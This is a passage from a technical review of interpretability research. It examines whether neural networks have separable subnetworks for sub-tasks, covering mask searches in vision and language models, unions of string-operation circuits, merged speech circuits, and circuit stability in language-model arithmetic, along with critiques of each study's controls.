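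Another possible explanation for the number result is that the mask, which keeps 1 percent of the weights and still performs the subroutine, isolated only one of several routes to the same answer. Deleting those weights would then do little damage, because the rest of the network could still perform the subroutine, much as the addition networks seemed to contain spare adders. A gap near zero after removal could mean that the network kept both subroutines (redundancy) or lost both (entanglement), and the test statistic for the gap doesn't distinguish these cases.

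The ResNet50 networks trained on Inside-Number did have a removable subnetwork for number. In the same architecture, then, number was separable when paired with inside but not detectably separable when paired with contact. Each rule had its own networks, trained from scratch, so the experiment does not show whether a network would reuse one number detector for both rules.

Lepori and colleagues checked whether the results depend on the spare capacity of a large network. They pruned the Number-Contact ResNet50 networks, keeping only the weights needed for good performance on the whole rule, then repeated the search for subnetworks and found much the same pattern.

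### How separate the weights are

The overlap analysis used one network, a ResNet50 trained on Inside-Number, because its two masks covered the same layers. Repeating the search for inside gave almost the same subnetwork each time, with a Jaccard index between 0.96 and 0.99 in every layer. For number, the index was only 0.13 to 0.52, so different runs found different weights that did the same job. Between inside and number, the index was 0.03 to 0.12 in the image-recognition layers and 0.24 to 0.32 in the final MLP.

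Lepori and colleagues take the low overlap between subroutines as further support for modularity. The comparison is slightly uneven, because they calculated this overlap using only the weights that all three runs selected. This shrinks the number subnetwork considerably, since its runs disagreed. The inside masks kept about 27 percent of the available weights and the number masks about 15 percent. Two random sets of these sizes would have an index of about 0.11, which is close to the overlap in the image-recognition layers.

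Most of the image masks also covered only the later layers. For each network and subroutine, the researchers could mask the whole network or only its later stages, and in 16 of the 18 ResNet50 cases the mask began at the third or fourth of four stages. Everything before that point stayed switched on, both when they ran the subnetwork alone and when they removed it. A ResNet50 that passes both tests may therefore detect edges and outlines with shared weights and separate the "inside" and "number" subroutines only near the end. Shi and colleagues later found a similar pattern in arithmetic networks, where specialisation was strongest in the last hidden layer. In BERT-Small, by contrast, 21 of the 24 masks covered the whole network.

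### Pretraining helped with language only

Lepori and colleagues repeated the experiments with networks pretrained before they saw the compound rule. For BERT-Small, they started from published weights trained on ordinary text. The effects of removing a subnetwork became more consistent across all the language tasks, and the search depended less on its random starting point. The subnetworks for subject-verb agreement shrank from between 50,000 and 3.4 million weights to between 8,500 and 840,000.

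Two of the three pretrained networks failed to learn the singular anaphora task, reaching only about 65 percent, so the result for that task comes from a single network.

Pretraining gave ResNet50 no visible benefit, but it was very different from BERT-Small's pretraining. ResNet50 learned to match two altered versions of the same picture, using only pictures from the three rules. BERT-Small was pretrained on a large amount of varied text, in which knowing whether a noun or verb is singular or plural often helps to predict other words. A network whose pretraining required a subroutine in many contexts may be more likely to have separate weights for it. This comparison can't establish that, because the model, the data and the amount of pretraining all differ.

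### Masks find working subnetworks in untrained networks too

Earlier experiments supported the worry that training a mask may create a subnetwork instead of finding one. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou and colleagues showed that masking a network with random weights, without changing the weights, could raise its accuracy on handwritten digits well above the 10 percent expected from guessing. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan and colleagues gave each connection a score, ran the network with only the highest-scoring connections, and trained the scores while leaving the random weights alone. *Slot Machines* (2021) reports that on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their subnetwork of an untrained ResNet50 performed as well as a trained ResNet34, a smaller network of the same family.

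Lepori and colleagues therefore trained masks on untrained ResNet50 and BERT-Small networks, and often found subnetworks that computed the target subroutine but not the other. In ResNet50, the gap between the isolated subnetwork's performance on the two subroutines did not differ significantly between trained and untrained networks for any of the six subroutines. In BERT-Small, it differed significantly in three of four cases, but the gap was larger in the untrained networks, if the coefficient means what its label suggests.

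This is unsurprising given how they trained the masks. The search rewards a subnetwork for answering questions about inside on examples where contact is irrelevant, so a successful search tends to produce a subnetwork that detects inside and ignores contact, whatever the original network was like. All 16 significant results for the subnetwork alone show that the search worked, but they are very weak evidence that the trained network used those weights as an inside detector.

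In the removal test, when Lepori and colleagues removed the subnetworks from untrained ResNet50 networks, accuracy fell to chance on both subroutines, so there was no gap between them. Removal from trained networks differed significantly from this control for three of the six ResNet50 subroutines. The other three, both halves of Inside-Contact and the number half of Number-Contact, did not.

For ResNet50, the control adds less to the removal test than it may seem to. An untrained network can't do the contact task, so it has no ability to preserve when a researcher deletes its inside subnetwork. Its gap was almost bound to be zero, so comparing a trained network with it mostly repeats the test of whether the trained network's gap differs from zero.

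When one subroutine's subnetwork was removed from the untrained BERT-Small networks, they often did well on that subroutine and badly on the other, the reverse of what a compositional network should do. A trained network can therefore differ sharply from this control without showing the predicted effect. For the verb subroutine, for example, the trained network's removal result was far from that of the untrained networks (χ² of 70.1) but not significantly different from zero (χ² of 1.7).

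Six of the ten cases with an untrained control pass both removal tests: the inside and number subroutines in the ResNet50 networks trained on Inside-Number, the contact subroutine in those trained on Number-Contact, and the subject, pronoun and antecedent subroutines in BERT-Small. These six provide most of the study's evidence for structural compositionality. The two significant Wide ResNet50 results, both for contact, are also consistent with it.

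### How the researchers chose the search settings

The search for a mask has its own settings, including the learning rate, the starting value of s and the layer at which masking begins. Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations for every network and subroutine, which took about 2,400 hours on a graphics processor. They discarded settings whose subnetwork scored below 90 percent on its own training task. From the rest, they picked the combination with the largest removal gap on validation data, which are examples set aside for choosing settings.

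They chose the settings that made each network look most compositional. They then trained three new masks with those settings and measured the gap on separate test examples. This removes much of the luck from the final numbers, but the results still depend on how they selected the settings. If some settings tend to split a network cleanly and others don't, the reported result describes the most favourable of 24 ways to divide the network.

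Searching for the best subnetwork is a reasonable way to establish structural compositionality, which, as they define it, requires only that a suitable subnetwork exists. A claim about how large the separation typically is would need settings chosen on other grounds, such as the smallest mask that performs its task. The search also makes the failures more informative, because eight of the 16 cases showed no significant removal gap even with settings chosen to produce one.

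Lepori and colleagues gave the untrained networks the settings that had worked best for the corresponding trained networks, to keep the comparison close. But this gave the trained networks 24 chances to show a gap and the untrained ones only one. A more even control would also search for the best settings for the untrained networks. This would probably change little for ResNet50, since its untrained networks had no ability left to preserve. It could matter for BERT-Small, where the control networks also produced gaps and different settings might have changed their size or direction.

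The researchers also had to specify the subroutines before searching for them. A network might divide the Inside-Contact task differently, for example by detecting whether two outlines cross and whether one shape surrounds the other's centre, but the search would still look for inside and contact. If a subnetwork for one of these then failed the removal test, the researchers could not tell whether the network had no parts or had different ones. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest methods that find subnetworks without requiring the subroutines to be specified in advance.

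### Later masks, and what they add

*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) applied continuous sparsification to language models with up to a billion weights, to find the weights that make bigram predictions, which guess the next word from the current word alone. In Pythia 1B, 0.17 percent of the weights outside the embeddings were enough to produce predictions that correlated at 0.96 with true bigram statistics. The search also found fairly good bigram subnetworks in untrained models, especially when those models were given trained word embeddings, so masks on random weights remain a problem at this scale.

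The bigram study's removal test has a control that Lepori and colleagues did not use. Deleting a random set of weights of the same size, spread over the same parts of the model, had almost no effect, whereas deleting the bigram subnetwork left the model repeating a single common word. This is strong evidence that the model needs those weights. But structural compositionality predicts the opposite result, because removing one part should leave the others working. Bigram prediction seems to underlie nearly everything the model does, so this experiment extends the method to larger models but not the conclusion about separate parts.

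A subnetwork's behaviour may also be misleading about how it works. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained a small transformer to translate English into Japanese. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the test sentences, such phrases described indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". The whole model translated 47 percent of these correctly. They then trained a mask on other sentences of the new kind, and the subnetwork it kept scored 91 percent.

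They then erased information about the grammar of the modified indirect objects from the subnetwork's internal activations. A solution that combined phrases by grammatical rules should have failed almost completely. The subnetwork lost some accuracy but kept much of it, so Kumon and Yanaka concluded that it partly relied on a shortcut that does not use grammar in this way. The same caution applies to a mask trained on "inside". The weights it picks out give the right answers on the examples used, but they may be detecting something that only correlates with "inside", just as being the second word correlates with being the subject.

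Some newer methods train the mask on the removal test. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies one of these, DiscoGP, to speech models. DiscoGP learns masks over weights and over the connections between components, with a loss term that pushes the rest of the network towards random guessing on the task. This should catch backup routes that an ordinary mask misses, such as a possible spare counter in the Number-Contact networks. But it makes the removal test less independent, because the mask was trained to make the rest of the network fail. Testing whether the rest can still do a different task is then more informative.

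*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) makes a broader objection to learned masks. If the weights outside a subnetwork play no part in a task, running them at half strength should change the result as little as deleting them does. A mask of zeros and ones tests weights only at full strength or fully deleted, and partly restored weights might interfere with the subnetwork in ways that full deletion hides. The paper considers it very unlikely that subnetworks found this way would survive a deliberate search for harmful partial deletions, and therefore unlikely that they match the network's real mechanism. This is an expectation, and the paper reports no such search on the inside and contact subnetworks. Running one would take fairly little effort and would help show which of the six best-supported cases hold up.

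The paper also points out that these masks are fitted to whole sets of examples. A subnetwork that handles the inside task on average may combine several mechanisms, each used for only some pictures.

Shi and colleagues measured each weight's effect instead of training a mask, so they could not assemble a working subnetwork by search, and much of the objection from untrained networks does not apply to their arithmetic results. They found the same kind of selectivity for logical rules such as AND and XOR, for arithmetic on pictures of handwritten digits, and in a small transformer. However, they ran the selected weights alone and did not report how the network performed without them. Their training also specified the parts, so their results do not show whether a network separates parts that it never has to report. The removal results of 2023 bear on that question.

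## Ten string operations: combining circuits

If a network has separate machinery for each operation, combining two of the pieces should produce something that can do more than either alone. Shi and colleagues tried this by connecting an adder to a multiplier by hand. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried a simpler method on a transformer that edits strings of symbols. They found a circuit for each of ten operations, merged pairs of circuits by switching on every unit in either one, and tested the merged circuits on other operations. One merged pair performed an operation correctly 78 percent of the time, while neither of its circuits exceeded 6 percent alone.

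### The grammar and its operations

The data come from Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, who wanted to test whether networks can handle nested instructions. They generated the instructions with a probabilistic context-free grammar, which is a set of rewriting rules with a probability attached to each:

S → F₁ S | F₂ S , S | X

An expression S is either a string of symbols (X), a one-string operation (F₁) followed by an expression, or a two-string operation (F₂) followed by two expressions separated by a comma. Operations can therefore nest. In "append swap F G H , repeat I J", swap turns F G H into H G F, repeat turns I J into I J I J, and append joins the two to give H G F I J I J.

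| Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| copy | A B C D | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | A B C D | D C B A |
| swap | A B C D | D B C A |
| shift | A B C D | B C D A |
| append | A B , C D E | A B C D E |
| prepend | A B , C D E | C D E A B |
| remove_first | A B , C D E | C D E |
| remove_second | A B , C D E | A B |

Hupkes and colleagues used 520 symbols and never repeated a string argument, so that memorising examples would not help. A transformer got 92 percent of ordinary test commands entirely right, but 72 percent when the test required new combinations of familiar parts and 50 percent when the commands were longer than those in training. A network can therefore do well on ordinary test commands without learning fully general operations.

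### How they found a circuit for each operation

Mondorf and colleagues trained one transformer of about 58 million weights on all ten operations, including nested commands. Its six-layer encoder reads the command, and its six-layer decoder writes the answer one symbol at a time. Every layer has an attention module and an MLP block, and each decoder layer also has a cross-attention module that reads the encoder's output. When tested on one type of operation at a time, the model got at least 94 percent right on the six one-string operations, 98 and nearly 100 percent on the two removal operations, 85 percent on append and 83 percent on prepend.

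They masked activations, whereas the picture study masked weights. Each of the 30 modules adds 512 numbers to the residual stream at every position, which gives 15,360 units, each kept or removed at all positions together. They trained a mask for each operation with continuous sparsification, the method Lepori and colleagues used, on 16,000 examples that contained only that operation, used once or nested inside itself. They optimized each mask so that the circuit matched the full model's output, with the usual penalty on size.

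A removed unit still outputs its average value over examples of the same operation, and this choice affects most of the results. Suppose a unit outputs about 0.9 when the command is "copy" and about 0.1 otherwise. Its average over copy examples is 0.9, so removing it from the copy circuit leaves a constant signal that the command is "copy". Wang and colleagues' reference sentences for the Mary task avoided this problem. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) object more generally that replacement values often retain traces of the original input, and they prefer to set removed parts to zero.

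To score faithfulness, Mondorf and colleagues compared the circuit's probabilities for the next symbol, p, with the full model's, q:

F = 1 − [KL(p ‖ m) + KL(q ‖ m)] / (2 log 2), where m = (p + q)/2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. F is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have no outcome in common. F is lenient between these extremes. If the full model is certain of the correct symbol and the circuit splits its probability evenly between that symbol and a wrong one, F is still 0.69. Accuracy is stricter because the whole output has to be right.

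The researchers checked the search on four small transformers that a compiler called Tracr had built from written programs, so they knew the true circuits. The search recovered every neuron. In the trained model, five searches for the prepend circuit, each with a different random seed, produced identical masks.

A search that keeps finding the same circuit may still miss others. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a second Mary circuit while penalising any connection the first one used. Both circuits completed the sentences perfectly, but they shared 4.1 percent of their combined connections. The string experiments show a milder version of this problem. When Mondorf and colleagues repeated the search with removed units set to zero, the new copy circuit had a Jaccard index of 0.19 with the original, which was lower than the original's overlap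 with the circuits for most other operations.

### Circuit sizes and overlap

The copy circuit is the smallest, at 13 percent of the units. Echo keeps 15 percent, repeat 20 percent, and reverse, swap, shift and remove_second 16 percent each. The other three operations that take two strings have much larger circuits, at 28 percent for remove_first, 34 percent for append and 39 percent for prepend. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that more complex operations use more of the model.

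The penalty on size explains some of this difference. After searching for good settings, they used a penalty ten times weaker for the two-string operations than for the one-string ones. When they weakened the repeat penalty by the same factor, the repeat circuit grew from 20 to 32 percent of the units, almost the size of the append circuit. The copy circuit grew only from 13 to 16 percent. Remove_second stayed small even with the weaker penalty, so the operation also affects circuit size, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

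Most pairs of circuits have a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. Reverse, swap and shift overlap more with one another, at 0.36 to 0.42. Copy and echo have an index of 0.39, and append and prepend have the highest, at 0.46. One-string circuits overlap less with two-string circuits, generally between 0.18 and 0.28.

Mondorf and colleagues did not compare these values with chance, but the chance level can be calculated from the sizes they report. The table's third column gives the expected index for two random sets the same sizes as the circuits. For the last column, each random set also has the same share of every module as the real circuit. Matching the shares matters because all ten circuits keep 37 to 49 percent of the decoder's last cross-attention module, while the one-string circuits keep almost nothing in the later decoder MLP blocks.

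| Pair | Measured index | Random, same size | Random, same share of each module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse and swap | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Copy and echo | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Append and prepend | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Copy and append | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The close pairs share far more than expected by chance. Copy and append share only slightly more than they would by chance, even though appending amounts to copying two strings in a row. These values are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

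Mondorf and colleagues also describe the copy circuit as largely embedded in the others, but by their figures each of the other circuits contains only 42 to 57 percent of it. These figures are uncertain, because with the reported circuit sizes, an index of 0.27 between copy and repeat would mean that the repeat circuit contains about 53 percent of the copy circuit, not the 42 percent they report.

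### Running one operation's circuit on another

The overlap between two circuits does not predict whether one can perform the other's operation. This table shows the percentage of outputs that each circuit got entirely right when it ran alone, with the removed units replaced by the circuit's own average values.

| Circuit | copy | echo | repeat | reverse | swap | shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
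| copy | 99 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 16 | 1 |
| echo | 83 | 93 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| repeat | 90 | 6 | 86 | 12 | 21 | 1 |
| reverse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 1 | 0 |
| swap | 65 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 94 | 7 |
| shift | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95 |

The reverse circuit contains slightly more of the copy circuit than the repeat circuit does, but the repeat circuit copies correctly 90 percent of the time and the reverse circuit never does. The reverse, swap and shift circuits overlap closely but mostly fail at each other's operations.

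The echo, repeat and swap circuits can all copy, but the copy circuit can't echo or repeat. One explanation is that the other three operations include copying as a step. For example, the model could repeat a string by copying it twice. If so, the repeat circuit should contain most of the copy circuit, but it contains only about half. The model may have more than one way to copy, or the copy circuit may include units that copying doesn't need.

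The average values could also explain this. The copy circuit only had to match the full model on copy commands, so it did not need units that distinguish "copy" from "swap", and its removed units hold values typical of copying. It would then tend to copy whatever the command. Its faithfulness scores on swap commands support this explanation. They average 0.64 over all output positions, but only 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping require different symbols. The circuit's 16 percent accuracy on swap may come from nested commands, because swapping a string twice restores it.

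The repeat circuit, by contrast, still responds to the command word. On copy commands, it matches the full model almost perfectly at the point where a copy should stop and a repeat should continue.

The two-string circuits are also asymmetric. The prepend circuit, the largest, handles the widest range of operations, scoring 73 percent on prepend, 64 percent on append, 41 percent on remove_first and 88 percent on remove_second. No other two-string circuit can prepend at all. The remove_first circuit scores 55 percent on remove_second, but the remove_second circuit scores zero on remove_first. The published results do not include one-string circuits running two-string operations, or the reverse, so they don't show whether the copy circuit can perform any part of append.

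The results for one-string operations change when removed units are set to zero instead of to average values. The echo and repeat circuits found with zeros perform the copy operation correctly only 1 percent of the time, compared with 83 and 90 percent with averages. The zero-ablated repeat circuit gets 23 percent on its own task but 55 percent on echo. Mondorf and colleagues found the zero-ablated circuits less faithful, which is one reason they rely on averages. Still, the finding that several circuits can copy depends on what replaces the removed units. The two-string results change much less.

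### Taking the union

Mondorf and colleagues combine two circuits by keeping every unit that is in at least one of them. For example, in a model with six units, if the repeat mask is 1 1 0 0 1 0 and the reverse mask is 0 1 1 0 0 0, their union is 1 1 1 0 1 0. The order of the circuits matters because units in neither circuit, here the fourth and sixth, are held at their average values on the first circuit's task. If the fourth unit averages 0.2 on repeat examples and 0.9 on reverse examples, repeat ∪ reverse holds it at 0.2 and reverse ∪ repeat holds it at 0.9.

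In the real model, the repeat circuit keeps 20 percent of the units and the reverse circuit 16 percent. With an index of 0.27, their union keeps about 36/1.27, or 28 percent. The published results cover five unions of one-string circuits, each in one order. The table compares accuracy before and after merging. The first number in the last column is the accuracy of the better of the two circuits running alone.

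| Union | First circuit's operation | Second circuit's operation | Gains on other operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeat ∪ reverse | repeat: 86 → 69 | reverse: 96 → 10 | echo: 6 → 78 |
| swap ∪ reverse | swap: 94 → 60 | reverse: 96 → 45 | shift: 7 → 33 |
| swap ∪ repeat | swap: 94 → 84 | repeat: 86 → 0 | reverse: 27 → 56; shift: 7 → 31; echo: 6 → 13 |
| shift ∪ echo | shift: 95 → 56 | echo: 93 → 46 | copy: 83 → 94 |
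| reverse ∪ echo | reverse: 96 → 80 | echo: 93 → 6 | swap: 8 → 27; shift: 0 → 15 |

Only the first union performs a new operation well. The others gain only a partial ability to perform one, and the echo circuit could already perform copy. Every union also loses accuracy on both of its original operations, sometimes almost completely. For example, repeat ∪ reverse contains every unit of the reverse circuit but reverses only 10 percent of strings correctly.

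Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the second circuit moves the first circuit's activations towards a state in which the model can solve another of its tasks. They conclude that circuits combined this way can represent new functional abilities, which they say suggests some degree of modularity.

### Composition or a larger piece of the model

Echo requires copying a string and then fetching its last symbol again. The repeat circuit can copy, and the reverse circuit has to fetch the last symbol first, so their union may improve on echo because it can do both steps. The same union gets 4 percent on swap and 0 percent on shift. If adding any units improved performance in general, those operations should have improved too.

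But the full model already performs echo almost perfectly. A circuit is that model with some units disabled, and a union restores some of them. With enough units restored, any circuit will perform all ten operations. The repeat circuit may also have been close to echoing already, because the two outputs are identical until the string has been written out once and echo has to repeat the last symbol. On its own, the repeat circuit has a faithfulness of 0.83 on echo over all positions. The extra units might fix the ending without contributing anything specific to reversal.

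Two comparisons in the published results favour the repair explanation. Adding the repeat circuit to the swap circuit raises accuracy on reverse to 56 percent, but adding the reverse circuit raises it only to 45 percent. If the reverse circuit supplied the ability to reverse, adding it should help more. Adding either the repeat circuit or the reverse circuit also raises the swap circuit's accuracy on shift from 7 percent to about a third, although neither added circuit can shift strings by itself.

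Size does not explain everything, however, because some unions lose abilities that their member circuits had. The average values probably cause some of these losses. In all five unions, the circuit that supplies the averages keeps a larger share of its original accuracy than the other circuit does. When repeat supplies the averages in its union with reverse, it keeps 80 percent of its accuracy, while reverse keeps 10 percent. When swap supplies the averages, repeat loses its own operation entirely. The units outside a circuit seem to signal which operation to perform, so a union has both circuits' units but only one circuit's signal. Running each union twice, with a different circuit supplying the averages each time, would test this directly, but the published tables include only one order.

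The most useful control that Mondorf and colleagues did not run is a random addition of the same size. The reverse circuit adds roughly 1,300 units to the repeat circuit. A researcher could instead add 1,300 random units, with the same number in each module, keep the repeat averages and measure accuracy on echo. If many such random additions also raised accuracy to about 78 percent, the union's accuracy would be little evidence about the role of the reverse circuit. If accuracy stayed near 6 percent, the reverse circuit's units would matter, and the next step would be to try units from other circuits.

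Comparisons of this kind are common for single circuits. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) tests whether a circuit is more faithful than random circuits of a chosen size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperforms all of its random sets. These tests show that a circuit is good at the task it was found for. A union of two circuits needs the same test on a task that neither circuit was found for.

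The grammar also allows a more direct test of composition. The command "repeat reverse A B C" should give C B A C B A, and the full model was trained on nested commands like this. If the repeat and reverse circuits are parts that the model combines, their union should handle this command, and a union of two other circuits should not. Mondorf and colleagues tested their unions only on sets of examples that each contained one type of operation. Applying repeat and reverse in either order does not produce echo, so success on echo is weak evidence that the model passes the result of one operation to another.

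Mondorf and colleagues also didn't run a removal test like the one in the picture experiments, and they say that their method does not guarantee complete circuits. Without deleting the reverse circuit and checking whether the model can still swap and copy, they can't show that the operations depend on separate parts.

### A favourable setting for finding parts

Parts are easier to find in this experiment than they would be in most networks. The researchers know the ten operations in advance, and each command names its operation, whereas nothing in the picture task did. The model is also small and learned only these operations. Finding modularity here would be encouraging, but it would not establish that a language model trained on general text organises its abilities the same way.

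The narrow training also makes sharing harder to interpret. For every operation, the model has to read symbols, move them from the encoder to the decoder and stop at the right place. Some of the overlap between circuits could come from these common steps. The ten operations include no unrelated task to serve as a control.

### Merging 39 speech circuits

In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) later tried unions of circuits on HuBERT, a model trained on recorded speech. They mistakenly describe the string experiments as limited to models compiled with Tracr, which Mondorf and colleagues used only to check their search method.

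Wei and colleagues found 39 circuits, each detecting whether a particular vowel or consonant is present in a spoken syllable. Simply merging two vowel circuits gave much worse results than running them separately. They identify two causes. Some circuits keep 2 to 3 percent of the weights in a matrix and others 15 to 20 percent, so the denser circuit dominates the union. Circuits also interfere with each other, because a weight that helps one can harm another. Interference would also explain why the string unions lost abilities that their member circuits had.

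Their repaired method rescales the masks to balance dense and sparse circuits, then works through the model one weight matrix at a time. It merges the masks for a matrix only if every circuit's detection score stays within 0.02 of its score when run separately. On a test of choosing among 15 vowels, the merged circuits scored 81.8 percent and the separate circuits 82.3 percent. Circuits can therefore be merged with little loss if a test at each step rejects harmful merges.

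The researchers then used the merged circuits to transcribe whole syllables, which no individual circuit could do, and got 64.8 percent right. The 39 separate circuits got 66.0 percent right in the same system. One further circuit decides whether the consonant or the vowel comes first, and the system puts the detected sounds in that order. The ability to transcribe syllables comes from how the researchers connected the circuits, as the new ability did with Shi and colleagues' adder and multiplier.

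The merged system shares 99.5 percent of its mask matrices between at least some of the sounds, and 30.3 percent between all of them. These figures count matrices in which the circuits could use a common mask without much harm. They do not show that the original circuits used the same weights.

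## Arithmetic and Boolean expressions: stable circuits and generalisation

Lepori and colleagues left open whether a network with separable parts does better on new combinations of those parts. A related question is whether a model that uses the same circuit for every version of a task also gets new versions right. The SCAN experiments gave a hint of such a link, because masks trained on some commands failed on others, but they did not compare networks that reuse more with networks that reuse less.

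*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) proposed circuit stability, a measure of how similar a model's circuit remains as the task varies. Sun's motivating example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. A model that applies one procedure at every length could handle strings of any length, but a model that learns a new procedure for each length must fail at some length because its capacity is limited.

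### Comparing the circuits of two subtasks

Sun avoids having to decide which parts of the model belong to a circuit. Every edge e in the model's graph instead gets a score, which is the average change in a measure L when that edge is ablated:

c(e) = E[L(M without e) − L(M)]

Here M is the model and E is the average over the task's examples. Sun calls the full list of scores a soft circuit, in contrast to a hard circuit, which keeps or drops each edge. For L, Sun uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the intact model's predictions and the ablated model's. An edge therefore scores highly if it affects the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right. Sun estimates the scores from gradients.

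Sun then divides the task into subtasks, for example by the number of digits in an addition problem, and finds a soft circuit for each. To compare two soft circuits, c_s and c_s′, Sun ranks the edges in each by score and calculates Spearman's rank correlation, K(c_s, c_s′). Suppose a model has five edges, which rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one subtask and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another. Four ranks differ by one place, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 4/(5 × 24), or 0.8.

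Two soft circuits are α-equivalent if their correlation is at least α. A model is ε-circuit stable on a task if

min over S of E[K(c_s, c_s′)] > ε

where S ranges over the ways of dividing the task that the researcher considers, and s and s′ are subtasks drawn at random from S. Common subtasks come up more often in these draws, so they count for more. The minimum means that a model has to be stable under every division.

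Rank correlation gives the order of the least important edges as much weight as the order of the most important ones. It also compares where computations happen rather than what they do, and Sun acknowledges that two different circuits could carry out the same procedure. Since overlap alone can mislead, as it did with the string circuits, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) measures both shared edges and cross-task faithfulness, which is how well one task's circuit performs another task. Sun did not test this between subtasks.

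### Sixty-four kinds of addition

Sun studied addition in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with 2 billion weights and about 79,000 edges. Each prompt contained three solved examples and a new problem. Each of the two numbers had one to eight digits, which gives 64 combinations of lengths, with one soft circuit for each.

With α at 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed a single family, so they share some machinery. At 0.6, they split into roughly five families: the two numbers have equal lengths, their lengths differ by one, the first is longer, the second is longer, or the second has only one digit. Most of the splitting happened between 0.58 and 0.79.

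Sun then measured accuracy on 1,000 problems per subtask. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

| Digits in first number | 1 in second | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 90 | 80 | 81 | 82 | 84 | 75 | 71 |
| 2 | 95 | 94 | 85 | 69 | 58 | 47 | 43 | 29 |
| 3 | 93 | 86 | 88 | 80 | 63 | 41 | 35 | 33 |
| 4 | 93 | 81 | 79 | 85 | 69 | 47 | 20 | 28 |
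| 5 | 90 | 79 | 73 | 69 | 75 | 44 | 24 | 7 |
| 6 | 85 | 70 | 63 | 58 | 60 | 67 | 22 | 7 |
| 7 | 78 | 62 | 49 | 34 | 28 | 28 | 48 | 7 |
| 8 | 69 | 43 | 34 | 31 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 22 |

Gemma uses different circuits for a + b and b + a, although a model that had learned that the two are equal should use the same one. Its accuracy usually differs too. It did better with the longer number first in 23 of the 28 mirrored pairs, and the average advantage over all 28 was 8 points. The largest gap is between a six-digit number plus a two-digit number (70 percent) and the reverse order (47 percent). But circuits and accuracy match only loosely. Accuracy is 69 percent for an eight-digit number plus a one-digit number and 71 percent for the reverse order, although these subtasks belong to different families.

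The equal-length family is the best evidence that the circuits reflect the model's actual ability. Accuracy is 67 percent for two six-digit numbers, 22 percent for a six-digit number plus a seven-digit one, and 48 percent for two seven-digit numbers. Length alone can't explain why adding two seven-digit numbers is easier than adding a six-digit number and a seven-digit one. The model writes its answer from left to right, so equal lengths may help by letting it pair first digit with first digit. That would make these problems easier and their circuits alike, without the similar circuits causing the higher accuracy.

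Accuracy can still be low within the same family. Along the equal-length diagonal, it falls from 95 percent to 22 percent. The circuits for seven plus seven and eight plus eight are equivalent at α = 0.6 and share many of their 200 top-scoring edges, but the model's accuracy is 48 percent on the first and 22 percent on the second.

Sun's explanation is that the model reuses a procedure for adding single digits, so its errors build up smoothly as the numbers get longer. A fitted curve matches the equal-length results closely, with an R² of 0.998:

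accuracy ≈ 1 − 0.027 × 0.95^(−4.07x)

where x is the total number of digits in both numbers. But this curve does not describe errors that accumulate over independent steps. If each step were 95 percent reliable and two-digit addition took at least four steps, as Sun estimates, accuracy would be at most 81 percent. The model gets 94 percent. The curve also has three adjustable constants for eight data points, and it predicts a negative accuracy for nine-digit numbers. The decline is smooth, but the fit does not show that the model reuses a one-digit adder.

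Sun does not report a correlation between circuit similarity and accuracy across the 64 subtasks, or control for the length of the numbers. Nobody controlled which sums appeared in Gemma's training text, so it is unclear which of these problems were new to the model. The results therefore concern how accuracy varies with length, and are only indirect evidence about generalisation beyond the training data.

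Sun also chose to divide addition by the length of the numbers, but the model may divide it differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found largely distinct groups of MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B for different digit positions, such as units and hundreds.

### Parentheses in Boolean expressions

Sun's other algorithmic task was evaluating Boolean expressions such as "not (True and False)". The model was Phi-1.5, which has 1.5 billion weights and about 128,000 edges. The expressions had up to nine words and six levels of nested parentheses. Sun compared the circuits for expressions with and without parentheses.

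In Boolean expressions whose only operator is "not", parentheses never change the answer, so a model that had learned this could use the same circuit with or without them. Phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits for the two. Adding parentheses lowered its accuracy by 40 percent and often made it reverse its answer.

Parentheses can change the value of an expression that also contains "and". For example, "not (True and False)" is true, but "not True and False" is false. Phi-1.5 again used different circuits with and without parentheses, but it was about equally accurate on both and its answers were more consistent. The results were similar when Sun added "or".

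The circuits differed significantly in all three comparisons, but only one difference came with a large loss of accuracy. Sun concludes that circuits should change where the task's structure requires it, so more stability is not always better. This refinement is sensible, but it makes the measure less useful for prediction, because a researcher has to know the task's correct structure to tell whether a low score is a bad sign.

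The comparison within the "and" expressions is also coarse. Parentheses change the meaning of some expressions but not others, such as "(not False) and True". If the model followed the rules of precedence, its circuits should change mainly when parentheses change the meaning. Separating the two kinds of expression would test this.

### Sports statements and chain-of-thought

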